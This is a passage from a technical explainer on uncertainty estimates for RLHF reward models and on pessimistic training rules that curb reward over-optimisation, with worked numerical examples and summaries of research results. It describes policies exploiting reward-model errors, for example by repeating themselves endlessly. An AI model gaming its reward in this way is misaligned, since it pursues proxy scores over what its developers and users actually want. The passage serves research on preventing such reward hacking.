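Comparisons identify only differences in reward, so a posterior can look far more uncertain than it is. Suppose a developer trains three reward models. The first gives responses A and B rewards of 2 and 1, the second gives them 7 and 6, and the third gives them −3 and −4. All three predict that A beats B 73% of the time, yet the standard deviation of each response's reward across the models is 5.

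*RewardUQ* calculates the bounds on a preference probability by comparing a high estimate of one reward with a low estimate of the other. If each estimate lies one standard deviation from the mean, the probability that A wins ranges from 0.01% to over 99.99%, even though all three models give the same probability. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty proportional to (r(winner) + r(loser))² to each ensemble member's training loss. The penalty depends on the sum of the two rewards and not on the gap between them, so it moves all three models towards rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, where the false disagreement disappears. They call this step crucial and often overlooked.

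A linear head has the same problem with any feature that all responses to a prompt share. Suppose the second feature in the example is a medical topic instead of repetition. Raters always compare answers to the same prompt, so no pair differs in topic, and the variance of that weight stays at 1. If A and B both answer a medical question and A is one unit politer, their rewards have standard deviations of 1.005 and 1.000 at η = 1, so the shared topic hides nearly all of the difference in uncertainty between the two responses. The standard deviation of the gap between their rewards is only 0.1.

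Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, deal with this by centring the features. A common training method samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If z̄ is the average of the group's features, the standard deviation of a response's reward relative to the group is

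√((z − z̄)'H⁻¹(z − z̄)).

Anything the whole group shares cancels. From this, Ono and colleagues derive the posterior probability that a response which seems better than average is really worse. For the group of A and B, that probability is 2% at η = 1 and 27% at η = 0.1, so widening the posterior has a large effect on a training method that uses it. They present this formula as an alternative to their own method, which avoids H because computing H requires the reward model's training data. Developers who use someone else's reward model often don't have that data.

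If the policy has drifted so far that every response in the group repeats itself, z̄ contains the repetition too, so centring on the policy's own responses cancels the uncertainty about the repetition along with the topic. Subtracting the features of a reference-policy response instead would remove the topic but keep the repetition.

### Adapters, ensembles and dropout

A posterior over only a linear head leaves out uncertainty about the features. Ono and colleagues prove that a small change to all of a reward model's weights can shift a response's relative reward at least as much as a change of the same size to the last layer alone. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, extended the posterior to some of the deeper layers by combining the Laplace approximation with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a language model that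 uses little compute.

LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 weights instead of 17 million. An adapted Llama-2 7B has about 6 million such weights, so a full H would still have 36 trillion entries. The method, called Laplace-LoRA, therefore ignores correlations between layers. Within each layer, it approximates the curvature by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. One of these can be as large as the original weight matrix, so the method stores only a low-rank version of it.

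The last approximation treats the reward as a linear function of the adapter weights near their trained values. If g is the gradient of a response's reward with respect to those weights, the reward has variance g'H⁻¹g. For a linear head, g is z, which gives the earlier formula. The mean is the ordinary reward model's score, because Laplace-LoRA doesn't change any weights.

Laplace-LoRA selects the prior precision λ by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior, so it needs no separate validation data. However, in weight directions that no comparison covers, the variance stays at its prior value, 1/λ. The caution about unfamiliar responses therefore depends on a λ estimated from familiar ones, and on the assumption that weights are of similar size in covered and uncovered directions.

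The same group, Yang and colleagues, later applied Laplace-LoRA to reward models in the paper with the looping answer. They found that penalising the resulting variance reduced over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. Their formula for H gives the data full weight, so it corresponds to η = 1.

Ensembles avoid computing H. A developer trains several reward models from different random starting points and uses the mean and standard deviation of their scores. To save computation, the reward models can share one language model and differ only in a small network on top or in their adapters. *RewardUQ* also penalises each reward model for moving far from its own starting point, which keeps the reward models different from one another.

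An ensemble has no explicit learning rate, and its spread can differ greatly from a posterior's. In the politeness example, suppose each member starts at a random draw from the prior and is trained with the prior's penalty for moving away from that draw. The members' weights for repetition never move, so their standard deviation is 1, as it should be. But if all the members train on the same 400 comparisons, the standard deviation of their politeness weights is 0.01, a tenth of the posterior's at η = 1. It rises to the correct 0.1 if each member trains on its own random resample of the comparisons. In Case 1, the developer would again have to resample whole raters.

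Monte Carlo dropout randomly sets some of a single network's internal values to zero. Each random choice gives a different score, and the spread of the scores serves as the uncertainty estimate. Researchers interpret this as a rough approximation to Bayesian inference, but on a linear head it can give less uncertainty where pessimism requires more. Zeroing a feature changes the reward in proportion to the feature's weight. With a 10% chance of dropping each feature, the reward for one unit of politeness has a standard deviation of 0.07, while the reward for one unit of repetition, whose weight is zero, has a standard deviation of zero. Dropout in deeper layers may behave differently.

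Another family of methods learns the posterior during fine-tuning. One of them, BLoB, gives each weight in half of the adapter its own mean and variance, and trains these to maximise the log-likelihood minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the prior. This objective is the optimisation form of the Gibbs posterior, restricted to tractable distributions, and the multiple is 1/η after adjusting for batch size. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that their probabilistic adapter adds about 420,000 parameters and takes about 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA. They tested it on models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, but on reasoning and language tasks rather than reward modelling.

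*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared most of these approaches on question-answering tasks. The Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary fine-tuning when there were few training examples, but all the methods performed about equally well when there were many. Laplace-LoRA used far more memory than the others, and its results were inconsistent. It did especially badly when training sets started with only ten examples and grew, and the researchers suspect that its curvature estimates were poor in that setting.

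They also found that temperature scaling, a much simpler method, was often competitive. It divides all of a trained model's logits (its raw scores) by one number, chosen on validation data. In a reward model this would rescale every reward gap by the same factor, so it wouldn't help a pessimistic training method identify which responses have unreliable rewards. Good calibration on familiar data therefore doesn't show that a method's uncertainty is useful against over-optimisation.

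Samplawski and colleagues came closer to that problem by adding noise to medical images. On the noisiest images, ordinary fine-tuned models remained confident in their wrong answers, while Laplace-LoRA and the variational methods were much less certain. Temperature scaling again did well. But random noise makes every answer worse, whereas optimising a policy selects for the particular responses that the reward model overrates.

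### Cold posteriors

A developer who widens a posterior because the model is wrong sets η below 1. But researchers often find that power posteriors over neural networks predict better when η is above 1. They call this the cold-posterior effect because an η above 1 corresponds to a temperature below 1. Wenzel and colleagues described it in 2020, and later work has proposed several causes.

Laurence Aitchison argues in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) that careful labelling is one cause of the cold posterior effect. If each labeller gives an image a particular label with probability p, and the image enters the dataset only when three labellers agree, the probability of that label is p³ instead of p, which amounts to η = 3. Other explanations involve the prior. If the usual normal prior on the weights favours bad functions, raising η helps by reducing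 the prior's influence.

Training and sampling methods can also cause the effect. Researchers often add cropped or flipped copies of each image, and a naive implementation then gives the data too little weight, which a higher η corrects. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) reviews earlier work in which one team stopped adding these copies and the effect vanished. Another team found no effect after drawing extremely accurate samples from an image classifier's posterior, which suggests that crude sampling may sometimes contribute.

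No single explanation covers all cases of the cold posterior effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) produced the effect separately with artificial curation, with modified copies of training examples, and with bad priors. The modified copies were sufficient to produce the effect but not necessary, and a real curated dataset did not show it.

Knowing that a model is wrong is not enough to determine whether η should be above or below 1, because misspecification can cause either underfitting or overfitting. In the regression of Grünwald and van Ommen, the wrong model overfitted, so giving the data less weight (η below 1) helped. Cold posteriors (η above 1) seem to contradict this result, but *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* resolves much of the conflict. It shows that the cold-posterior effect implies underfitting, meaning that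 the ordinary posterior fits the data less closely than it should.

Even a best η above 1 may mean little, because McLatchie et al. and Ray et al. both found that cross-validation often selects an infinite η when the model is correct.

Copied or correlated votes in a preference dataset are a reason to lower η. Agreement between several raters can justify raising it, but only if the analysis also accounts for the pairs on which they disagreed. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, three raters judge each pair, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. A then wins 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%, of the remaining comparisons. The estimated reward gap is 2.54 instead of 0.85, three times too large, and raising η to 3 only makes the posterior narrower around the wrong value.

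The effect of tempering on pessimism depends on whether the developer tempers the prior as well as the likelihood. In the earlier example, applying η = 10 to the likelihood alone leaves the variance for repetition at 1 and raises its ratio to the variance for politeness to 991. Tempering the prior as well reduces the variance for repetition to 0.1, so pessimism gives less protection against repetitive responses, where the learned reward is least reliable.

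### RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* tests four of these constructions on reward models: a Bayesian linear head, an ensemble of 20 small networks on frozen features, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and dropout with 20 random masks. The dropout version trains a policy by direct preference optimisation and calculates the reward from the ratio of the response's probabilities under the trained and reference policies.

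The researchers, from ETH Zurich, trained reward models on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preference pairs. They started from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. They tested the adapter ensemble and the dropout method only up to 4 billion parameters because these methods needed more computation.

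Their main score rewards correct, confident predictions and subtracts a penalty for wrong, confident ones. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two rewards don't overlap. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and is confident about 40 of those and about 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is

0.40/(0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20) − 0.05/(0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80) = 0.34.

A model with the same accuracy and no uncertainty would be confident every time and score 0.40, so the score doesn't always favour the more cautious model. The researchers partly guarded against this when choosing settings by first excluding models with poorly calibrated predictions or bounds.

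The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but came behind the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods with frozen features did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model, whose features already suited the task. With a general Qwen3 model, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which can change the features during training. Most earlier studies started from general models, and the researchers suggest those studies could have got better results by starting from reward models.

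The score improved by smaller amounts as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off with size, but the rate of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose.

The predicted probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, the average difference between predicted and observed frequencies was below 0.1, and the bounds missed the observed frequencies by less than 0.01 on average. Across all settings, the error in the bounds was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter model.

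The test of the bounds can detect intervals that are too narrow but not ones that are too wide, because bounds of 0 and 1 on every probability would pass. The widths also depend on how many standard deviations the researchers chose for each method. They used 0.5 for the linear head and 2 for the small-network ensemble and dropout. A penalty coefficient that works with one method may therefore be badly wrong for another.

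*RewardUQ* deliberately doesn't train any policy against these rewards, to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of reinforcement learning. It ranks methods on existing pairs of responses, and a method that does well on those could still give narrow intervals for the responses that a policy finds by optimising.

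## Turning the posterior into a cautious training signal

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both need a single score for each response, so the developer needs a rule that reduces the response's distribution of rewards to one number. That rule determines how much uncertainty about the reward lowers the score.

### Rules for combining rewards

Suppose an ensemble of ten reward models scores two answers to the same prompt. Eight members give answer A a reward of 2 and the other two give it −2. All ten give answer B a reward of 1. The standard deviation is 1.6 for A and zero for B. Every common rule scores B at 1, but the rules disagree about A:

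| Rule | Score of A |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 |
| Mean minus k variances, with k = 0.5 | −0.08 |
| Mean minus k standard deviations, with k = 1 | −0.40 |
| Lower 10% quantile | −2 |
| Minimum | −2 |

Only the mean puts A above B. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* points out, the mean isn't a cautious rule, because one faulty member can raise it. If nine members score a response 0 and one scores it 20, the mean is 2. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, and it has no coefficient to tune. But it can be too cautious, and it becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. The lowest of five draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.16, and the lowest of a hundred averages −2.51.

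A variance penalty lowers the score when members disagree in either direction. If the two dissenters gave A a reward of 6 instead of −2, the variance would still be 2.56 and the mean would be 2.8. With k = 0.5 the score would be 1.52, which is lower than any member's reward and lower than the 2 that A would get if all ten members agreed on 2. The right value of k also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the standard deviation by ten and the variance by a hundred, so k must be divided by ten for a variance penalty to have the same effect.

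For a normal posterior, a lower quantile is the same as a standard-deviation penalty. The 5% quantile, for example, is the mean minus 1.64 standard deviations. For a small ensemble, quantiles can jump, as A's do from −2 at 10% to 2 at 25%. Averaging the worst members gives a smoother measure, which is 0 for the worst 40% of A's rewards. This average is called the conditional value at risk, and Hahami and colleagues suggest it for reward distributions with heavy tails.

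### An adversary who pays to change the odds

Hahami and colleagues derive a single formula that connects the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Imagine an adversary who wants a response to have a low average reward. The adversary can replace the posterior p over that response's reward with any other distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The response's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

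minimum over Q of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)].

The Gibbs posterior solves a problem of the same form, so the same algebra works here. Let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q*(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/β) / Z. Then r = β × (log p(r) − log Q*(r) − log Z), and substituting this into the total gives

β × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z.

The first term is zero when Q = Q* and positive otherwise. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, which shifts probability towards low rewards, and the score is

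**−β log E[exp(−r/β)]**,

where E is the average over the posterior. This is the entropic rule, named after the entropic risk measure in finance. The table applies it to answer A, whose rewards follow an illustration by Hahami and colleagues.

| β | Adversary's weight on the two low members | Exact score | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
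| 0.25 | over 99.99% | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the two low-reward members from 20% to 93%. This lowers the average reward to −1.73, and adding the KL penalty of 1.27 gives a total of −0.46.

As β grows, the penalty for changing the odds outweighs the gain, so Q approaches p and the score approaches the mean of 1.2. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest reward, and the score approaches the minimum of −2. When β is small, the score is roughly the minimum plus β × log(1/share), where the share is the fraction of members that give the lowest reward. At β = 0.25, this is −2 + 0.25 × log 5 ≈ −1.60.

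The variance penalty comes from assuming a normal posterior. In that case the adversary's best move is to lower the mean by variance/β, at a cost of variance/(2β), so the score is exactly

mean − variance/(2β).

This is a variance penalty with k = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is only an approximation, and at β = 0.25 it gives answer A −3.92, far below every member. A normal distribution with A's mean and variance has a tail below −2, and the adversary can move weight into it, but the ensemble contains no such rewards. (Hahami and colleagues divide by nine instead of ten when they estimate a variance from ten members, which would make the approximations −0.22 and −4.49 at the two lower values of β.)

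Hahami and colleagues suggest that one could add a correction for skewed distributions when using larger ensembles. For answer A, the first correction improves the estimate at β = 4, changing it from 0.88 to 0.82. At β = 1 it makes the estimate worse, changing it from −0.08 to −1.10 when the exact value is −0.46.

Despite these errors, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles. Ten reward models are a sample from the posterior, and the true reward may be lower than any of their scores. If the posterior is a standard normal distribution and β = 0.25, the correct score is −2. The exact formula applied to ten draws can't go below the lowest draw, which averages −1.54. The variance formula can go lower, but it relies on a noisy estimate of the variance, with a typical error of 47% for ten models and 71% for five.

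The adversary could also have a fixed budget instead of paying a price. *DR-SAC* (2025), which trains agents to cope with changes in their environment, uses a theorem by Hu and Hong for this case. The adversary may choose any Q whose KL divergence from p is at most δ, and the score is then

maximum over β of [−β log E[exp(−r/β)] − βδ],

so the budget determines β. For a normal posterior this works out to the mean minus √(2δ) standard deviations. A standard-deviation penalty therefore corresponds to a fixed budget and a variance penalty to a fixed price. With a budget, the adversary can distort every response's distribution by the same amount. With a price, the adversary distorts wide distributions more than narrow ones.

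### Why averaging doesn't produce caution

If we trust the posterior completely, we don't need an adversary. The reward is the only uncertain part of the training objective, so averaging the objective over the posterior replaces each reward with its mean. Training on mean rewards therefore gives the policy with the highest expected objective.

Pessimism therefore needs a further reason. One is that a bad response may matter more than one that is good by the same amount. Another is that the posterior may be wrong, especially where it depends mainly on the prior. In the earlier example of politeness and repetition, the raters' choices contained no information about repetition, and a policy trained on the posterior mean would lose no reward by repeating itself endlessly.

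A different way of averaging makes uncertainty attractive. Researchers sometimes derive the KL-regularised policy by treating the choice of a response as an inference problem, an approach called control as inference. They introduce an imaginary event, "this response is optimal", and give it probability exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible reward is zero. Starting from the reference policy and conditioning on this event gives reference × exp(r/β), the usual optimum. If the reward is uncertain, the laws of probability require averaging exp(r/β) over the posterior. Hahami and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training on

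β log E[exp(r/β)],

which is never lower than the mean. For answer A, it gives 1.78 at β = 1 and 1.94 at β = 0.25. The exponential is responsible: at β = 1, each reward of 2 contributes 7.4 to the average and each reward of −2 contributes only 0.14, so the objections of the two low members barely count.

*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) describes the same formula in terms of a risk-seeking utility. With a scale of 1, a gain of 2 adds 6.4 to this utility and a loss of 2 subtracts 0.9. Under the pessimistic rule, the same gain adds 0.9 and the same loss subtracts 6.4.

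Optimism can be sensible for an agent that learns from its own choices. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives an example in which one action gives a reward of 1, another always gives 2 or always gives −2 with equal probability, and many others give slightly less than 1. Trying the uncertain action once reveals its reward. An agent that exponentiates mean rewards rarely tries this action, because its mean reward is 0, and the agent's expected loss grows with the number of other actions. An agent that averages the exponentials over the posterior tries it sooner, and its expected loss is at most 2.2 however many other actions there are.

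Training a policy against a fixed reward model never resolves the uncertainty about reward, because no person labels the doubtful responses the policy produces. In the example, the uncertain action would remain a gamble with a mean of 0, while the alternative gives a certain 1. At β = 1 the optimistic rule values the gamble at 1.33 and chooses it, while the entropic rule values it at −1.33 and chooses the certain 1.

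Developers who collect new labels between rounds of training can use both attitudes to uncertainty. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a method with two policies. The first produces the best responses it can, and the second produces responses whose rewards are as uncertain as possible relative to those of the first. People then compare the two policies' responses. The paper recommends pessimism for training on a fixed dataset.

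### What the learning rate adds

When the posterior is normal and the data far outweigh the prior, dividing η by ten multiplies every variance by ten. This multiplies a variance penalty by ten and a standard-deviation penalty by √10, or about 3.2, just as raising k by the same factor would. Lowering η from 1 therefore has the same effect as raising k to k/η for a variance penalty, or to k/√η for a standard-deviation penalty.

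In Case 1, for example, the dataset records each of ten opinions ten times. The estimated gap between the two responses is 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.22 at η = 1 and 0.69 at η = 0.1. With k = 1, lowering η from 1 to 0.1 reduces the pessimistic estimate of the gap from 0.63 to 0.16. Leaving η at 1 and raising k to 3.2 also gives 0.16. Tuning k therefore also compensates for a posterior that is too narrow or too wide, which Hahami and colleagues suspect happens in practice.

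The equivalence fails where the prior matters. In the politeness example, the variance is 0.01 for one unit of politeness and 1 for one unit of repetition. The table shows the variance penalty for each under three settings.

| Setting | Penalty for one unit of politeness | Penalty for one unit of repetition |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1, k = 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| η = 0.1, k = 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.5 |
| η = 1, k = 5 | 0.05 | 5 |

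Lowering η increases only the penalty for politeness, whereas raising k also increases the penalty for unfamiliar responses. k is therefore the more useful setting here for a developer worried about unfamiliar responses. If the prior is tempered as well, lowering η is again exactly equivalent to raising k.

η and k also differ when the posterior isn't normal. Suppose there are only two candidate reward functions. One gives a response a reward of 2 and the other gives it −2, and the data favour the first by four to one. With equal prior probabilities, the posterior is 80% to 20%, as for answer A. Setting η = 0.1 reduces the odds to 4^0.1, or 1.15 to one. The mean falls from 1.2 to 0.14, but the variance rises only from 2.56 to 3.98, because it can't exceed 4. Multiplying k by ten would leave the mean alone and make the penalty ten times as large. The minimum rule doesn't depend on η at all,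 since both candidates keep some probability.

A developer can also lower η only for the copied votes in a dataset. Adjusting a single k can't have the same effect, because raising k also penalises responses with independent votes.

### Two Gibbs distributions

The optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β), so it is also a Gibbs distribution, over responses, with learning rate 1/β. Xiong and colleagues call it the Gibbs policy and write η for the KL coefficient, which is β here.

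The method therefore has two learning rates. The first, η, controls how far the comparisons move beliefs about the reward. The second, 1/β, controls how far the reward moves the policy from the reference. Lowering either makes the final policy more cautious, but they correct different errors. Lowering η for the copied votes in Case 1 corrects the confidence in one reward gap, whereas lowering 1/β would keep the policy closer to the reference on every response, including those whose rewards are well established.

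The entropic rule introduces a third quantity, the adversary's penalty coefficient. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the policy's β, so the variance coefficient becomes 1/(2β) and needs no tuning. They call this a principled default, but say that the two penalty coefficients have distinct roles and need not be equal, and that they chose equal values for simplicity.

Tying them makes the policy very sensitive to β. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give answer A or answer B. At β = 1, training on the mean rewards makes A 1.2 times as likely as B, while the entropic rule makes A about a quarter as likely. At β = 0.25, training on the mean rewards makes A 2.2 times as likely as B, while the entropic rule makes B about 33,000 times as likely as A. For a normal posterior, uncertainty lowers a response's log-odds by variance/(2β²), so halving β quadruples this reduction.

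Practical values of β are often much lower. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.05 when they trained policies on human preferences. With that value, the tied coefficient would be 10, and the variance formula would give answer A a score of −24.4. The tie also leaves no free coefficient to compensate for a posterior that is too wide or too narrow, so Hahami and colleagues say it makes calibration essential. A developer who sets the adversary's penalty separately can use η to correct the posterior's width and the penalty to provide the remaining caution.

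### Pessimism over whole reward functions

So far the adversary has changed the reward of each response separately. But a reward function covers all responses, and if it is wrong about one, it will be wrong in a related way about others. A second form of pessimism lets the adversary choose one reward function from a set of plausible ones. The developer solves a max-min problem to find the policy that does best against the adversary's choice.

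Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, solve the inner part for a linear reward w'z, where z is a response's features. Let ŵ be the estimated weights. The plausible set contains every w for which

(w − ŵ)'H(w − ŵ) ≤ k².

If H is the precision matrix of a normal posterior, this set is a credible region. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of some reference responses. The lowest average reward in the set, relative to the reference, is then

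ŵ'g − k × √(g'H⁻¹g).

This is again the mean minus k standard deviations, but of the policy's average reward rather than each response's reward. The guarantees that Zhu and colleagues prove for the resulting policy depend on how well the comparisons cover the best policy's responses.

The max-min rule and a penalty on each response differ when errors cancel across responses. Suppose nobody knows whether raters like formal language, and the weight on formality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A policy answers half its prompts formally (a feature value of +1) and half informally (−1). With k = 1, a penalty on each response subtracts 1 from every answer. The max-min rule subtracts nothing because the policy's average formality is 0, so any reward function that gives the formal answers lower scores gives the informal ones higher scores by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues prove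 that the max-min rule is never more conservative than the corresponding penalty on each response.

To train with this objective, Zhang and colleagues calculate the adversary's choice for the current policy and use it to score responses. The worst weights in the set are

ŵ − k × H⁻¹g / √(g'H⁻¹g).

In the politeness example, suppose the policy's answers contain one more unit each of politeness and repetition than the reference answers. With k = 1, the adversary lowers the weight on politeness only from 0.199 to 0.189, but lowers the weight on repetition from 0 to −0.995. Each unit of repetition now lowers the reward by about one point, so training reduces repetition. If the policy had become less repetitive than the reference, the adversary would have given repetition a positive weight. The penalty discourages any drift in a direction that the comparisons don't cover, whether the drift is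 good or bad.

Xiong and colleagues note that a penalty on each response is more practical because a standard training algorithm can use it like any other reward. The max-min version needs an estimate of the policy's average features, which change throughout training.

Choosing k is harder for whole reward functions. A one-sided 95% bound on a single reward needs k = 1.64. For a normal posterior over the 4,096 weights of a linear head, a region that contains the whole weight vector with 95% probability needs k of about 65. Training against the worst reward function in so large a region would change the policy little. Zhang and colleagues derive their region from a probability statement, but they found the right probability hard to set in advance, so they tuned the squared radius, trying 1, 5, 10 and 15.

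Their matrix also differs from the Bayesian one because it adds up the features of individual responses, whereas comparisons only provide information about differences between responses. If both answers in each of 400 pairs contain one unit of repetition, Zhang and colleagues' matrix counts 800 observations of repetition. The raters' choices contain no information about repetition in this case, so the matrix of differences correctly counts zero.

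### Measuring rewards from a reference response

Because comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward function, a pessimistic rule that uses raw rewards can ignore valid objections. Consider two reward models and three responses to one prompt:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward model 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimum of the raw rewards | 2 | 1 | 0 |
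| Minimum after subtracting the reference | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second model scores A no higher than the reference, but its scale happens to start at 7, so its scores never affect the raw minimum, and A wins. If we first subtract each model's score for the reference answer, the minimum is 0 for A and 1 for B. We have to subtract before taking the minimum, because subtracting one number from the final scores would not change their order.

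A linear reward has a related problem with features that all the responses share, such as the medical topic in the earlier example. Subtracting one standard deviation from each raw reward would penalise the politer of the two medical answers by only 0.005 more than the other, although the gap between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues, who give a similar example, remove the shared part by subtracting the features of a reference response.

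A variance penalty happens to avoid this problem here because the posterior errors in the two weights are independent. The variances are 1.01 and 1, and their difference, 0.01, is the variance of the gap. When the errors are correlated, the difference also contains a covariance term, and the developer still needs a reference.

The choice of reference responses determines what the policy falls back on. If they come from the reference policy, that policy has a relative reward of zero under every reward function and no KL penalty, so a policy that maximises the worst case must score at least zero. Xiong and colleagues show that, if the plausible set contains the true reward, this max-min policy is at least as good as the reference policy even where the comparisons provide poor coverage. Zhang and colleagues allow any acceptable answers as references, including ones that people wrote or preferred.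 Their penalty pulls the policy towards those answers, so poor references would pull it towards poor answers. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) also subtracts the reference policy's reward in its pessimistic objective.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, define a response's uncertainty as the distance between its features and those of typical responses from the reference policy, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies. They penalise this distance and prove that doing so is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in their reward model's feature space. But a feature can vary widely among reference responses even if no rater has compared responses that differ in it, so the distance may be small where the reward is still uncertain.

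Another approach compares a policy with the best alternative instead of a fixed reference. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) minimises regret, which is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best policy under a plausible reward function. Because the same function scores both policies, adding a constant to it doesn't change the regret.

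The regret rule and the max-min rule can choose very different answers. Suppose answer A has a reward of 10 under one plausible function and 0 under another, while B has a reward of 1 under both. The max-min rule chooses B, whose worst reward is 1. The regret rule chooses A, because A's largest possible regret is 1 and B's is 9. This is reasonable if 10 is a credible estimate of A's quality. But if the 10 is an error of the kind that over-optimisation exploits, the regret rule chooses A because of that error.

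## What happens when policies are optimised against pessimistic rewards

Researchers have tested several of these cautious rules by optimising policies against them, usually with a gold reward model in place of human judgement. A pessimistic reward is worth the extra effort only if it beats both a stronger KL penalty and early stopping, neither of which needs a posterior. Few of the experiments compare it fairly with both.

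### Best-of-n sampling

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of reward ensembles for RLHF in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. It came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of data and tools for RLHF research, and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments the researchers then flipped 25% of the labels, because human labellers disagree roughly that often. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models trained on the same labels, differing only in the random starting values of their last layer and in the order of the data.

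The experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats from the initial policy. There was no over-optimisation when the reward was the minimum of the five models' rewards, or when it included a variance penalty with k = 0.5. Averaging the five rewards also avoided it when the labels were clean, but not when a quarter of them were wrong. All three rules raised the final gold score above that of a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with the partly wrong ones. Averaging isn't pessimistic, so part of the benefit comes from having five models.

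These percentages compare scores at the end of the run, when a policy optimised against a single reward model may be well past its peak. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, a run that ends at 1.5 times the distance d at which the score peaks finishes 25% below that peak. An ensemble that reached the same peak and stayed there would finish 33% ahead. A developer with one reward model could do equally well by choosing a smaller n, but would need a way to find the peak.

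Yang and colleagues used almost the same set-up for their Laplace-LoRA reward models, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter proxy and the same kind of gold model. They sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Both teams estimated the result for every smaller n from one batch of N responses. They ranked the responses by proxy reward and weighted the response of rank i, counting from the worst, by the probability that it would win among n responses drawn at random:

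(i − 1 choose n − 1) / (N choose n).

With four responses and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. At n = 12,500 only the top response has any weight, so the end of Yang and colleagues' curves depends on just 1,000 responses.

The gold score of the ordinary reward model fell at large n, and penalising the Laplace variance or standard deviation considerably reduced the fall. The two penalties performed about equally, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance at small n. An ensemble of ordinary reward models also did much better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. That combination treats the members' errors as independent, so with five members it divides the average variance by five, and it doesn't count disagreement between members as uncertainty. In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues also claim a gain in reinforcement learning,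 but their results section covers only best-of-n.

### Reinforcement learning

Best-of-n can only select responses that the reference policy already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and can move it much further from the reference. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy through many small updates.

When Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the minimum rule and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. With flipped labels, the variance between the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with k = 0.1. The penalty therefore kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed. It can't help when they agree on a wrong score, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that a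 policy can over-optimise all the members of an ensemble at once.

An ensemble that needs less compute seems to work about as well. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models of the same size, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Three linear heads on one shared network led to about the same gold score as three separate reward models, and both did better than a single reward model.

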